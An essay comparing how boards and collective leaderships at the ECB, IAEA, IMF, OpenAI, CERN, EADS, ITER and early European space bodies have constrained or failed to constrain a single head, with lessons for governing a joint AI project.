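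Economists have two explanations for why chairs almost never lose votes. Claussen and colleagues show that this can happen when a chair controls proposals and the members are too confident in their own judgement. *The Role of the Chairman*, a study of the Federal Reserve's committee, argues instead that its chairman proposes only what a clear majority will support, since a defeat would damage his credibility. On this second account, the chair follows the committee rather than leading it.

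*The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair* (Riboni and Ruge-Murcia, 2020) uses transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee meetings to compare explanations of the chair's influence. The chair's proposal always passed with few dissents, but no chair, regardless of personality, could move far from the median view. The ECB cannot be studied this way because its minutes do not name speakers and its votes are secret.

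The president uses codewords such as "consensus" or "overwhelming support" to tell the press how the Council divided, as Grebe and Tillmann (2023) describe. Governors increasingly disclose details that the president leaves out. According to investingLive's *Lagarde* (2025), the March 2025 rate cut went through by consensus with Holzmann abstaining. In June Holzmann said he had cast the only vote against another cut, which went ahead, as FXStreet's *ECB's Holzmann* (2025) reported.

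Researchers have used such public remarks to study the disagreement behind "consensus". *Does politics drive conflict in central banks' committees* measures how far the positions that national central banks state in public differ in meaning from the president's. The difference depends partly on the ideology of the government at home. So the governors do disagree, partly for political reasons, even though they are banned from taking instructions from governments.

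### What kept the president in check, and what a new body could copy

Secure terms are the easiest feature to copy, because a treaty can provide them. Unlike a governor on the ECB's Governing Council, a European commissioner who leads a revolt against the president risks dismissal. But the Commission and the Governing Council also differ in their tasks and in how their members reach office, so this comparison alone cannot prove that secure terms explain why one constrains its president more than the other.

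Secure terms also do not stop critics from resigning. Axel Weber, Weidmann's predecessor, resigned from the Bundesbank in 2011 after opposing an earlier round of bond purchases, and Jürgen Stark left the Executive Board the same year over the same policy. Lautenschläger resigned from the Board two weeks after the 2019 package, more than two years before her term ended.

A new body would also have to stagger its terms well. ING's *Potential Lagarde exit fuels ECB succession talk* (2026) predicted that governments would settle three upcoming Board vacancies, including the presidency, as one package, with Germany, France and Spain claiming an informal right to a permanent seat. An eight-year term protects members from the people who appointed them once they are in office, but it doesn't prevent bargaining over the appointments.

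The governors' second protection is that each has an institution of their own. The president of the Bundesbank has economists to check the ECB's forecasts, a press office and a salary that the ECB does not pay. Board members have equally secure terms but none of these, and the loudest open dissent in 2012 and 2019 came from governors. I think having their own institutions mattered more than tenure, though a handful of cases is too few to be sure. One drawback, raised in the SAFE Finance Blog's *Should votes in the ECB Governing Council be disclosed*, is that most of the people who govern the euro owe their posts to purely national procedures and do not answer to any European body.

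A treaty cannot give a new body the decades of public trust that the Bundesbank had before the euro existed, but it could reserve seats for people who already run respected national institutions. For a joint AI project, these might be the heads of national institutes that test AI models, if they kept their own staff and had direct access to the project's models. Hammarskjöld would have worried about their divided loyalties. At the ECB, such loyalties have influenced members' opinions but have not stopped decisions, because members may not take outside instructions and have no veto.

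The ECB's narrow mandate is the hardest feature to copy. Its main duty is to keep prices stable, which it defines as inflation of 2% over the medium term. Everyone can see whether it is succeeding, and a court can review whether a measure serves that aim, as happened with the 2012 programme. The Council can usually reverse a decision it regrets, by raising the rate again or stopping its purchases. A laboratory that develops powerful AI has no such target, and it cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It could still have a separate committee decide one narrow question, such as whether a safety test is good enough for training to continue.

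## Can a strong board control a single director?

Most governments that want to limit the head of an international organisation keep a single director and put a governing board above them. The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has such a board. So does the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries short of foreign currency.

The two boards work under very different rules. The table draws on the IAEA's Statute and the IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement. The National Library of New Zealand has put the original 1944 text of the Articles online.

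| | IAEA Board of Governors | IMF Executive Board |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 35 states | 24 directors from 1992, and 25 since November 2024 |
| Votes | One each; a simple majority of those voting decides most matters, and two-thirds the budget | Weighted by countries' financial shares; the United States has about a sixth |
| Meetings | About five times a year, in Vienna | Several times a week, in Washington, where the directors live |
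| Chair | A governor whom the Board elects | The managing director |
| Appointing the head | The Board, with the approval of the conference of all member states, for four years | The Board, for five years |
| Dismissing the head | The article on the Director General contains no procedure | The directors can end the appointment whenever they decide to |

### The IAEA's governors

Under Article VII of the IAEA's Statute, the Director General hires and organises the staff but is subject to the Board's "authority" and "control". The Board writes the regulations that the Director General must follow, approves projects, recommends the budget and judges whether a state has broken its nuclear commitments. *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development* (Fyhr, 2024) calls the Board the agency's most important policy body.

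Much of the Board's strength comes from how states get their seats. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced state from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. In practice this fills 13 seats. The conference elects the other 22 members for two years, and in 20 of those seats a state cannot serve two terms in a row. The leading nuclear states therefore sit on the Board almost permanently. Their laboratories and intelligence services can check the agency's reports, much as national central banks can check the ECB's forecasts.

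The other members depend more on the Director General. Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board, so the staff have already interpreted the evidence by the time the governors see it. The Director General also has more experience. An elected state serves two years on the Board, while three people, Sigvard Eklund, Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, ran the agency from 1961 to 2009.

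In 2005 the United States tried to prevent a third term for ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraqi weapons. It gave up after finding too little support on the Board, where no state has a veto. A director can thus survive the hostility of a great power, although in 2002 the United States had led a successful campaign to dismiss the head of the chemical weapons inspectorate. If the governors themselves lost confidence in a Director General, they would have to argue that "control" includes dismissal, or wait up to four years for the term to end.

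### The IMF's chairman without a vote

The IMF's managing director looks weak on paper, because he or she chairs the Board but can vote only to break a tie, and an exact tie is almost impossible when votes depend on money. *Governance of the IMF* (2008), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examines how the system works in practice. The Fund set up this office in 2001 to review the Fund's work independently of the managing director. The office interviewed current and former directors, officials and staff, and its surveys were answered by authorities in 117 countries, 57% of current and recent Board members and 44% of senior staff.

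They judged that effectiveness was the strongest part of the Fund's governance and accountability probably the weakest. The Fund can act quickly in a crisis because most member countries are left out until a rescue package is nearly finished, which is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the design. The managing director and staff work out the package with a small group of senior officials, often from the seven largest rich economies, in calls and private meetings that rarely have official minutes. As a result, the Board does little more than ratify some of the Fund's largest decisions.

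Outside a crisis, by contrast, the Board took part in too much. It met for about 400 hours a year and spent about half of that time on individual countries. Yet on average only four of the 24 directors attended a routine review of a country's economy in person, and most of the others sent advisers. A fifth of Board members thought the Board added significant value to these reviews, while 40% of senior staff thought it added none or made them worse. The evaluators argued that a board so closely involved in every decision could not oversee management effectively. They wanted it to delegate routine business and concentrate on strategy and supervision.

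The directors also relied on the managing director for much of what they knew:

- Staff who reported to the managing director wrote the papers on which the Board decided. Each director's office had about ten people on average, while the Fund employed about 2,600.
- The managing director appointed both the Secretary, who administered the agenda, and the Legal Counsel, who advised on the rules. Any director had the right to put an item on the agenda, but many said this was hard to do in practice.
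- The Board rarely voted. As the IMF Independent Evaluation Office explains in an annex, the chair steered the discussion towards the widest possible consensus. The chair then wrote the summary that told staff what the Board wanted. More than four-fifths of Board members said these summaries were sometimes or often vague or contradictory.

Some directors were also afraid to object. Asked whether they could criticise staff and management without repercussions, 36% of Board members answered "rarely" or "only on some issues". Among directors from low-income countries, which are more likely to need the Fund's help, the figure was 67%.

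The directors' median time in office was 23 months, and new directors said they needed six months to a year to become fully effective. A typical director who had not already served as a deputy was therefore fully effective for 11 to 17 months, while the managing director had a five-year term.

Every managing director has come from Europe. European governments and other members of the G7 settled the choice among themselves, and the Board formally approved it. The Board could dismiss the managing director, but it had no standards for judging performance, no regular review and no agreed procedure for removal. Staff who wanted to report misconduct by the managing director had no channel that guaranteed confidentiality, and the officials who would have applied the code of conduct worked for the managing director. Of the Board members who answered the survey, 80% said the Board did too little to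 assess management.

These figures are based on opinions, and directors may blame management for their own failures. But the rules on appointments, papers and agendas are facts, and they all favour the managing director.

### Ten years later

A working group of directors produced a first response, IMF (2008), within about ten weeks. Then the financial crisis took priority. Kim, de Las Casas and Abrams (2018), in *Governance of the IMF*, revisited the evaluation ten years later and found progress on several points. Since 2011 the managing director's contract has included rules on ethics and an annual confidential talk with the directors about performance. Since 2016 the managing director has also used it to comment on the Board. The Fund opened its archives faster, created a risk office that reports to both management and the Board, and held more informal meetings where directors could comment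 on ideas early.

Many directors still thought management dominated decisions through its control of the agenda, staff and information. They described the annual review as a formality. In the 2018 survey, 17% thought the Fund had adequate ways of judging management and used them, up from 2% in 2008. Only 59 people answered, so the improvement is uncertain. The median time in office had fallen slightly, to 21 months. Kim and colleagues noted an earlier finding that strict page limits had sometimes kept essential information out of the reports directors used to make decisions.

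The Board's weakness was partly its own choice. In 2016 some directors proposed committees on risk and on staffing, but most of their colleagues and the managing director did not support the idea. The directors also unanimously rejected the main advice of 2008, to leave day-to-day decisions to management. They argued that they could not know whether the staff were following a strategy unless they saw individual loans and reviews. That is a serious objection, since a board that sees only summaries knows only what the managing director chooses to tell it. But a board member who sends an adviser with a written statement to most meetings isn't checking much either. The case for involvement is strongest when the board picks a few important decisions and has its own experts examine them.

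Some of the people Kim and colleagues interviewed wanted someone other than the managing director to chair the IMF's Board. The Bank of England made this change in 2012, after which its governor could no longer chair its supervisory board. The IMF would have to amend its Articles to do the same.

An allegation in 2021 tested the IMF Board's powers over its managing director. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank, reported that Kristalina Georgieva had pressed the Bank's staff to improve China's place in its 2018 ranking of business conditions. She was the Bank's chief executive at the time and had since become the IMF's managing director. She denied the allegation.

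The IMF's Board questioned both the law firm and Georgieva (IMF, 2021) and met eight times on the matter (The National, 2021). It concluded that the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and it expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021). The next year the Board and management published the results of a review of the Fund's own safeguards (IMF, 2022).

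This was more than ratification, because the directors had evidence that Georgieva's staff had not prepared. But the directors looked for conclusive proof, which is a stricter standard than the Articles require, since the Board can end an appointment whenever it likes. The governments behind them had other reasons to keep her. European governments wanted the matter settled before the annual meetings that week, according to the Reuters report *IMF board backs Georgieva after review of data-rigging claims*. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen's Call with IMF Managing Director* (2021), Yellen thought the report on the data-rigging claims raised legitimate concerns but saw no basis for a change of leadership without more direct evidence. The United States and the European countries together hold nearly half the votes, so removing Georgieva without their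 support would have required almost everybody else to agree. In 2024 the Board gave Georgieva, the only candidate, a second term.

### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, which the IMF's board has never done. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and when it set up a company in 2019 to raise money, the non-profit's board kept control of the company. Investors had no seats on the board, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained its models.

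By November 2023 the board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company.

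The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon sided with Altman, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video company Twitch. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return.

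The board had the power to dismiss Altman, and no court or shareholder overturned its decision. It lost because it did not control what the company needed to carry on without him. Nearly all the staff were ready to leave, and Microsoft had told them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft also had the computers and a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so they could have continued much of the same work there. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want Altman back.

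The board also gave the staff little reason to support it. It accused Altman of a lack of candour but offered no example, partly because of how it had gathered its evidence. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman at the outside directors' request and that most of its screenshots had come from Murati. He had sent it as a disappearing message because he feared that Altman would find out. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. On these accounts, the directors depended on Altman for information and had to protect their sources when they looked for it elsewhere, which made it hard to persuade 770 employees over a weekend.

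The directors won some concessions in the negotiations. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats at first, D'Angelo kept his, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. WilmerHale, which had also investigated the World Bank, carried it out. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its discretion, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that the directors had not expected it to destabilise the company. Altman rejoined the board on the day the summary was published.

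### What OpenAI changed

Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, has chaired OpenAI's board since Altman's return (Observer, *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health*, 2026). In December 2024 the new board proposed a structure in which the non-profit would own shares in the company but no longer control it. The board dropped this plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. The final agreement of October 2025 left the non-profit's board in charge of the business (WTOP News, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, 2026). Outside officials with legal powers therefore protected the authority that the board itself had been ready to give up.

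The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and has sole power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board. In July 2026 the chief executives of two banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined OpenAI's board, with Vince as chair of the audit committee (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*). *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the appointments to a stock market listing that could come in 2027.

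This board has more experience, better committees and clearer powers over safety than the one that dismissed Altman, but its independence from him is less clear. Altman sits on both the Foundation's board and the company's, and when the new structure began, so did every other member of the Foundation's board except Kolter. The Foundation's wealth is also tied to the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* gives the value at the end of 2025. If the Foundation dismissed a chief executive and the staff left, most of that value could disappear, so it has a strong reason to avoid a fight like the one the old board started. No public dispute since 2023 has tested whether the board could now make a dismissal last.

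### When boards constrain and when they ratify

The World Bank has almost the same design as the IMF, with a president who chairs a resident board, but its board did get rid of its head. Paul Wolfowitz, the Bank's American president, had arranged a transfer and a large pay rise for his partner, who worked there. In April 2007 the staff association called for his resignation. A group of seven directors then found that he had broken the Bank's rules. European governments wanted him to go, and when the White House stopped defending him, he agreed in May to resign.

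The World Bank's board had the formal power to dismiss its president, Wolfowitz, and OpenAI's board had the same power over its chief executive, Altman. Most of the Bank staff who spoke out wanted Wolfowitz to leave, while most of those at OpenAI wanted Altman back. The Bank's board could also cite documents about a specific breach, and the Bank's lenders and member states were not going to move their money to a rival that hired Wolfowitz. These two cases suggest, but do not prove, that a board can remove a head only if the organisation can keep working immediately afterwards.

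Boards have done best when they had a single, well-defined question to decide and evidence that did not come through the director, as in 2007 and, to some extent, in 2021. States with their own experts, such as the leading nuclear powers on the IAEA's Board, can get such evidence without waiting for a scandal. Boards have tended to approve what was put to them when a few powerful governments had already agreed on the answer, as with the IMF's crisis loans and its choice of managing director. They have also done so when their members left after about two years and had to approve a constant flow of papers written by the director's staff.

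A board that rejects nothing is not necessarily weak, because directors may hold back proposals they expect it to refuse. At the IMF, a better sign of weakness is that a third of the Board's members said they could not criticise freely.

The board of a joint AI project would have some advantages over OpenAI's old board. If the member governments owned the data centres, no supplier could offer a dismissed director the computing power to start again. The governments could also choose a deputy in advance to take over, and give the board a small technical staff whom the director could not appoint or dismiss. Keeping the researchers would be harder, because few people can do this work, companies compete for them, and many would probably follow a director they trusted.

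## What happened when joint technical projects had two heads or a weak one?

A joint AI project would have to build something, unlike the IMF or the European Commission, so joint accelerators, airliners, rockets and reactors are closer comparisons. CERN and EADS, the aerospace group that owned Airbus, each had two heads of equal rank for a time. The fusion project ITER and Europe's first rocket organisation, ELDO, each had one head with little power over the national teams that did most of the work.

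### CERN's two directors-general

CERN once had two heads because its member states had divided it into two laboratories. In the 1960s they planned a much larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), on a new site elsewhere in Europe, but they could not agree where. In 1970 John Adams, the British engineer in charge of the project, proposed building it beside the existing laboratory near Geneva, where it could use the machines already there. The states accepted, but they made the new site a separate Laboratory II. From 1971, CERN's *List of Directors-General* lists Adams as head of the new laboratory and Willibald Jentschke as head of the old one.

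The laboratories merged in 1976, but CERN kept two directors-general. According to CERN's *Léon Charles Van Hove*, Adams ran administration and the construction of machines and buildings, while Van Hove, a Belgian theoretical physicist, ran research.

The arrangement worked well enough. The SPS started up in June 1976, little more than five years into an eight-year programme. That year the physicist Carlo Rubbia and his colleagues proposed converting it to collide protons with antiprotons, their antimatter counterparts. The plan needed both heads' support, because Van Hove's physicists wanted to rebuild a machine that Adams had only just finished. CERN approved the conversion in 1978, and the discovery of the W and Z particles at the collider in 1983 won a Nobel Prize the next year. Much of the credit belongs to Simon van der Meer, the CERN engineer who had invented a way to concentrate antiprotons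 into a beam. Still, having two heads did not stop the laboratory from taking a large risk quickly.

CERN returned to one head in January 1981, when both men's terms had ended and Herwig Schopper took over. The merger was complete by then, so the original reason for having two heads no longer applied. Money probably mattered too. CERN's next accelerator needed a long new tunnel, and the member states approved it in 1981 without raising the annual budget, so Schopper had to close another collider to help pay for it. Under the old division, the heads of construction and research would have been on opposite sides of that choice, and only the council could have settled it. Both explanations are inferences from the timing, and neither implies that the two-headed arrangement had failed.

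### EADS and the A380

French, German and Spanish companies merged to form EADS in 2000. To keep either France or Germany from dominating, the shareholders appointed two chairmen and two chief executives, one from each country. Airbus, by far the largest part of the group, had its own chief executive.

In June 2006 Airbus announced a further delay to the A380, the largest airliner ever built. Engineers in Toulouse and Hamburg were responsible for different sections of the fuselage and could not reconcile the kilometres of wiring that connected the sections, FlightGlobal reported. The two sites had been using different versions of the same design software. Shares in Airbus's parent company, EADS, fell 26%, and EADS expected to lose about €2 billion in operating profit between 2007 and 2010, Fox News reported.

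Louis Gallois, who became the French co-chief that July, blamed the structure for much of the company's trouble. DW's *Double Trouble* quotes him as saying that it "creates a French camp and a German camp" and greatly slowed decisions. He knew the arrangement from experience, but he also benefited when EADS abolished it and made him sole chief executive.

One reason not to blame the two heads of EADS for the A380's wiring problems is that Airbus itself had a single chief executive throughout the years when the wiring went wrong. Noël Forgeard ran Airbus until 2005 and then became the French co-chief of EADS. According to FlightGlobal's *Executive shake-up at EADS and Airbus leaves mercurial Frenchman in control*, his successor at Airbus, Gustav Humbert, reported to him alone. So no two bosses had to agree about the A380. The mismatch in software is easier to explain by Airbus's history as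 a partnership of national companies, which merged into one only in 2001.

Projects under a single chief have had similar delays. Boeing delivered its first 787 in 2011, more than three years late, after leaving the design of large sections to outside suppliers. EADS went back to one chief executive in 2007, and its A400M military transport still arrived about four years late, although some of the causes predated the change.

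The dual structure probably did more harm once the crisis had begun. Forgeard and Humbert resigned in July 2006, and FlightGlobal reported that the new chief of Airbus, Christian Streiff, would answer to the German co-chief, Tom Enders. Streiff resigned in October. Airbus (2006) announced that Gallois would run Airbus and remain co-chief of the whole group, while the other divisions reported to Enders. Within a year and a half, responsibility for Airbus had passed from the French co-chief to the German one and back, when its factories needed steady instructions.

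In July 2007 Chancellor Angela Merkel and President Nicolas Sarkozy presented a new structure that kept the balance between France and Germany without giving two people the same job. Gallois became sole chief executive of EADS, Enders took over Airbus and another German, Rüdiger Grube, became sole chairman. HeraldNet's *EADS drops power sharing* (2007) reported that the two countries would swap these three posts every five years, and Enders did succeed Gallois in 2012.

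### ITER before 2015

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work on an industrial scale. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. On paper it has the same structure as CERN, with a single director-general under a council of the members.

CERN and ITER differ in how their members contribute. CERN's members pay money, which the director-general spends. ITER's members mostly deliver parts, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Every member has a "domestic agency" that hires the manufacturers and is legally independent of the central organisation. Bernard Bigot, a French scientist and senior official who became ITER's director-general in 2015, told the US Congress that these agencies were responsible for 90% of the project's value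 (Bigot 2016, *The ITER Project*).

In a 2015 article, Bigot used the reactor's doughnut-shaped vacuum vessel to show the effects of this division. Europe was to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea two. The contractors used different methods and tolerances, and each had to make its own test pieces. The central organisation had to fit the sectors together. Any change to one component affected others and set off negotiations between the central organisation, the members and the suppliers. These negotiations had already cost tens of millions of euros.

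The central organisation was divided as well. Each member supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large department and also acted as that member's official representative. Hammarskjöld had refused deputies of this kind at the UN in 1961.

The ITER treaty requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, led the 2013 assessment. His summary, which leaked to the *New Yorker*, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). Madia's team called the leadership weak, but Science (2014) reported that they also criticised the council, which acted only when it was unanimous and often voted on political grounds. When an agency disagreed with the central managers, it sometimes bypassed them and used its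 delegates to the council to put pressure on them.

The team made eleven recommendations. Those that bear most on the executive were to:

- replace the director-general sooner than planned, and hold the new one accountable for resolving conflicts;
- cut the number of senior managers and the bureaucracy;
- align the interests of the central organisation and the domestic agencies;
- draw up a realistic schedule.

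The council accepted all eleven in February 2014. None of them would have taken manufacturing away from the members.

People inside ITER disagreed about how much of the weakness came from the director-general's office itself and how much from Osamu Motojima, who had held it since 2010. Motojima said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the best candidate regardless of nationality. Robert Iotti, the American who chaired the council, replied that Motojima had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. The agencies also had failings that a stronger director-general could not have repaired alone. Research Professional News (2013) reported that an Ernst & Young review found Europe's agency had not been "fit for operation" when it became autonomous in 2007.

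### ITER since 2015

Bigot accepted the job on condition that he had full authority over the project. ITER (2015) announced that the council had empowered him to take technical and financial decisions for the whole project. Two deputies replaced the previous group, which had one from each member. A new Executive Project Board, made up of Bigot, the deputies and the heads of the seven agencies, met at least once a month to settle disputes. Joint teams took over the most critical parts, and the members paid into a reserve fund that Bigot could spend on design changes.

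His authority still had limits. The agencies kept their legal independence and controlled their own costs. Fourteen experts appointed by the council found "substantial improvement in project performance" in April 2016, by Bigot's account, but thought the rules for the reserve fund too narrow. The American Institute of Physics reported that the US Department of Energy, also in 2016, found the improvements promising but too recent to rely on.

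The schedule has kept slipping. The table gives the dates for first plasma (a brief first test of the machine) and for the two milestones that matter more to the research.

| Milestone | Plan of 2006 | Plan of 2012 | Plan of 2016 | Plan of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plasma | 2016 | 2020 | December 2025 | Dropped; research starts in 2034 with a more complete machine |
| Full magnetic energy | – | – | 2033 | 2036 |
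| Operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel for fusion power | – | – | 2035 | 2039 |

Bigot was not responsible for most of the five-year delay in 2016. Two years earlier, before his appointment, Physics Today had reported that 2023 was more realistic than the official date. The move from 2025 to 2034 exaggerates the later delay, because the 2025 test would have used less than 1% of the full current. The date for deuterium and tritium is the fairest measure of the years since the reform, and it slipped by four years over eight years.

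Costs are harder to compare, because each member supplies parts and values them itself. Science reported in 2014 that the estimate had tripled to at least €16 billion. Press estimates later put it at around €20 billion, and ITER added another €5 billion in 2024, according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. The true figure could be much higher. AIP reported in 2014 that the estimate for the American share, about 9.1% of the project, had risen from $1.1 billion to $3.9 billion. If every member's share cost as much in proportion, the total would be about $43 billion.

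ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, the difficulty of making components for the first time, optimistic planning and quality problems in "design, manufacturing, and project culture". A better project culture had been first on Madia's list, and Bigot had told Congress in 2016 that his team had fixed every concern the members raised in 2013 and 2014. His successor, Pietro Barabaschi, began another management reform in 2022. Even with a stronger director's office, ITER did not propose a new schedule until June 2024, though it had acknowledged since October 2020 that it would miss the 2025 date.

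More recent news from ITER is better. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported that Europe delivered its last vacuum-vessel sector in October 2026. Channel 24's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула* reported that ITER had installed six of the nine modules of the reactor's core, the sixth almost half a year early, and expected to install the last in mid-2027 instead of December 2027. The dates of 2034, 2036 and 2039 had not changed. South Korea ended up making four of the nine sectors and Europe five, so the project had managed to move work from one member to another.

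The reform is a weak test of what a strong director-general can do, because it came after the members had placed the main contracts. Bigot wrote that it was too late and too costly to reverse choices such as how to make the vacuum vessel.

### From ELDO to Ariane

In the 1960s, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) divided work on its Europa rocket among its member states. Britain built the first stage, France the second, Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. Each government placed contracts with its own companies. ELDO's secretary-general coordinated the work but could not direct the people doing it.

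ELDO's Europa rocket flew eleven times between 1964 and 1971 and never put a satellite into orbit. The Spectator (1970) called ELDO the "most preposterous" of Europe's multinational organisations and blamed the French second stage. But the last version of the rocket, launched after Britain and Italy had withdrawn, failed because of a different fault.

Most of the same governments also belonged to ESRO, a separate organisation for space research. Its director-general placed contracts with industry directly, and seven of its scientific satellites reached orbit between 1968 and 1972. The comparison favours ESRO, because small satellites are easier to build than a three-stage rocket and the United States launched all seven.

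In 1975 the two organisations merged into the European Space Agency (ESA), with a single director general. Its first rocket, Ariane, reached orbit on its first flight in December 1979. This success can't simply be credited to the new executive, because the governments had agreed to build Ariane in 1973, before ESA existed. France paid for more than 60% of the development, and its national space agency, CNES, managed the work. The engineers also had a head start because they based the first stage on one designed for a cancelled successor to Europa. The biggest change since ELDO was that one agency could now direct all the companies.

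The European Space Agency's single director general did not prevent responsibility from being divided on the Ariane 5 rocket. In 2002 the first flight of a more powerful version failed because of a fault in the main engine's nozzle. European Sources Online's *The Europa syndrome* traces the loss to layers of delegated responsibility. A Swedish company had built the nozzle for a German manufacturer, which was working for a French one, while two space agencies and an industrial architect wrote the specifications.

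Europe then made one company the prime contractor for the whole rocket. Ariane 5 flew 82 times in a row without failure between April 2003 and December 2017, though engineers had also redesigned the nozzle. The company was part of EADS, which still had two chief executives.

### A company as manager

Intelsat, the international organisation for communications satellites, avoided ELDO's problem by letting one member run everything. When 19 countries founded it in 1964, they appointed Comsat as manager. Comsat, a privately owned American company that Congress had set up two years earlier, chose the manufacturers and placed the contracts. Other members paid in proportion to their use of the satellites and were not guaranteed a matching share of the work.

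The results were good. Comsat's own anniversary account, COMSAT, says a call from New York to London cost $12 before the first satellite and $5 or less afterwards, and estimates that satellites carried about two-thirds of transoceanic communications. Some of this success had causes other than good management. American companies already knew how to build the satellites, NASA launched them, and customers were waiting to pay.

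Comsat also represented the United States in Intelsat and held more than half the votes. The other members therefore depended on a manager whom they could not outvote and whose duty to its own country might conflict with its duty to them. New agreements in 1973 reduced Comsat's voting power and ended its role as manager after a transition of several years, during which Intelsat built up its own staff under a director general. Membership kept growing and reached 109 countries by 1983.

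The members could make this change because they owned the satellites jointly and could hire other people to run them. An AI company in Comsat's position would be harder to replace if it kept the researchers or a copy of the model weights.

### Too many heads, or too little authority?

| Project | Heads | Authority over the parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, 1976–80 | Two, with different jobs | Full, on one site and from one budget | SPS in operation; antiproton collider approved |
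| EADS, 2000–07 | Two, in the same job | Incomplete; French and German plants worked differently | A380 about a year and a half late |
| ITER, to 2015 | One | Very little | First plasma four years late by 2012, cost tripled |
| ITER, since 2015 | One | More, but not over the agencies' costs | Fusion fuel delayed by another four years |
| ELDO | One | Very little | No satellite in orbit |
| Ariane, 1973–79 | One managing agency | Strong | Orbit on the first flight |
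| Intelsat under Comsat | One company | Full | A working system; members replaced the manager |

The number of heads explains little of this. CERN did well with two, while ITER and ELDO, with one each, had the longest delays or no success. The head's authority over the project's parts fits the results better, although seven cases with such different tasks cannot prove it. Fusion reactors are harder to build than communications satellites under any management, and governments may refuse to give up control precisely when a project is expensive and its outcome doubtful.

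A defender of single heads could reply that CERN did not really have two heads, since each man had the final say in his own field. This is partly right, because Adams and Van Hove rarely needed to make the same decision. The two chiefs of EADS, by contrast, were jointly responsible for the whole company, and their disagreements went up to shareholders who were also divided by nationality. So two heads seem workable when they have separate jobs and a board can settle the questions that fall between them. However, CERN tried this for only five years, and it may have worked just because the two men got on.

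For a joint AI project, the way members contribute may matter as much as who is in charge. Governments could pay money into one budget, as at CERN, or lend computing time, staff and data while keeping control of them, as ITER's members do with their parts. The seven states behind the European Future AI Initiative are considering the second approach for computing time. If each national centre also kept its own security rules and control over access, a director might need several governments' help to shut off the machines in an emergency.

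## Does collective rule stop one person from taking over?

None of the boards and colleges described so far has faced a head who tried to take over by force, because no head of an international organisation has had enough power to make that worthwhile. The UN's troops belong to the states that lend them, and the IMF's managing director has no police. The nearest exception is Bosnia, where from 1997 an international High Representative could impose laws and dismiss elected officials, but the soldiers who kept the peace there belonged to national armies.

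Most of the evidence on one person taking over comes from national governments, and much of it from dictatorships. A joint AI project would differ from a military junta in many ways, most importantly because its members would be states with their own courts and armies. But dictatorships are where people have most often tried to hold a powerful colleague to a bargain that no court would enforce, and political scientists have studied how those attempts turned out.

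### Rulers who began among equals

Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, built a mathematical model of a dictator and the allies who put him in office. The dictator is tempted to take more power than they agreed. The allies can deter him only by threatening a coup, which may fail, and they cannot see exactly what he is doing. Colleagues inside the regime are the main danger to a dictator. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian rulers who lost office by unconstitutional means after the Second World War, and 205 of them (about 68%) fell to a coup.

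The threat of a coup can fade as a ruler gains control, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a minister's share of posts and money is worth 30 to him. A successful coup would raise it to 60, and a failed one would leave him with nothing, so he gains on average from joining only if the chance of success is above one half. If the ruler puts a friend in charge of the secret police and the chance drops to 30%, joining is worth 0.3 × 60, or 18, on average. The ruler can then cut the minister's share to just over 18 without provoking him, and use the difference to gain more control, which lowers the chance again.

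In the model, this contest can end in a "contested" dictatorship, where the allies can still threaten the ruler and he has to share power, or an "established" one, where he has gathered so much power that they can no longer credibly threaten him.

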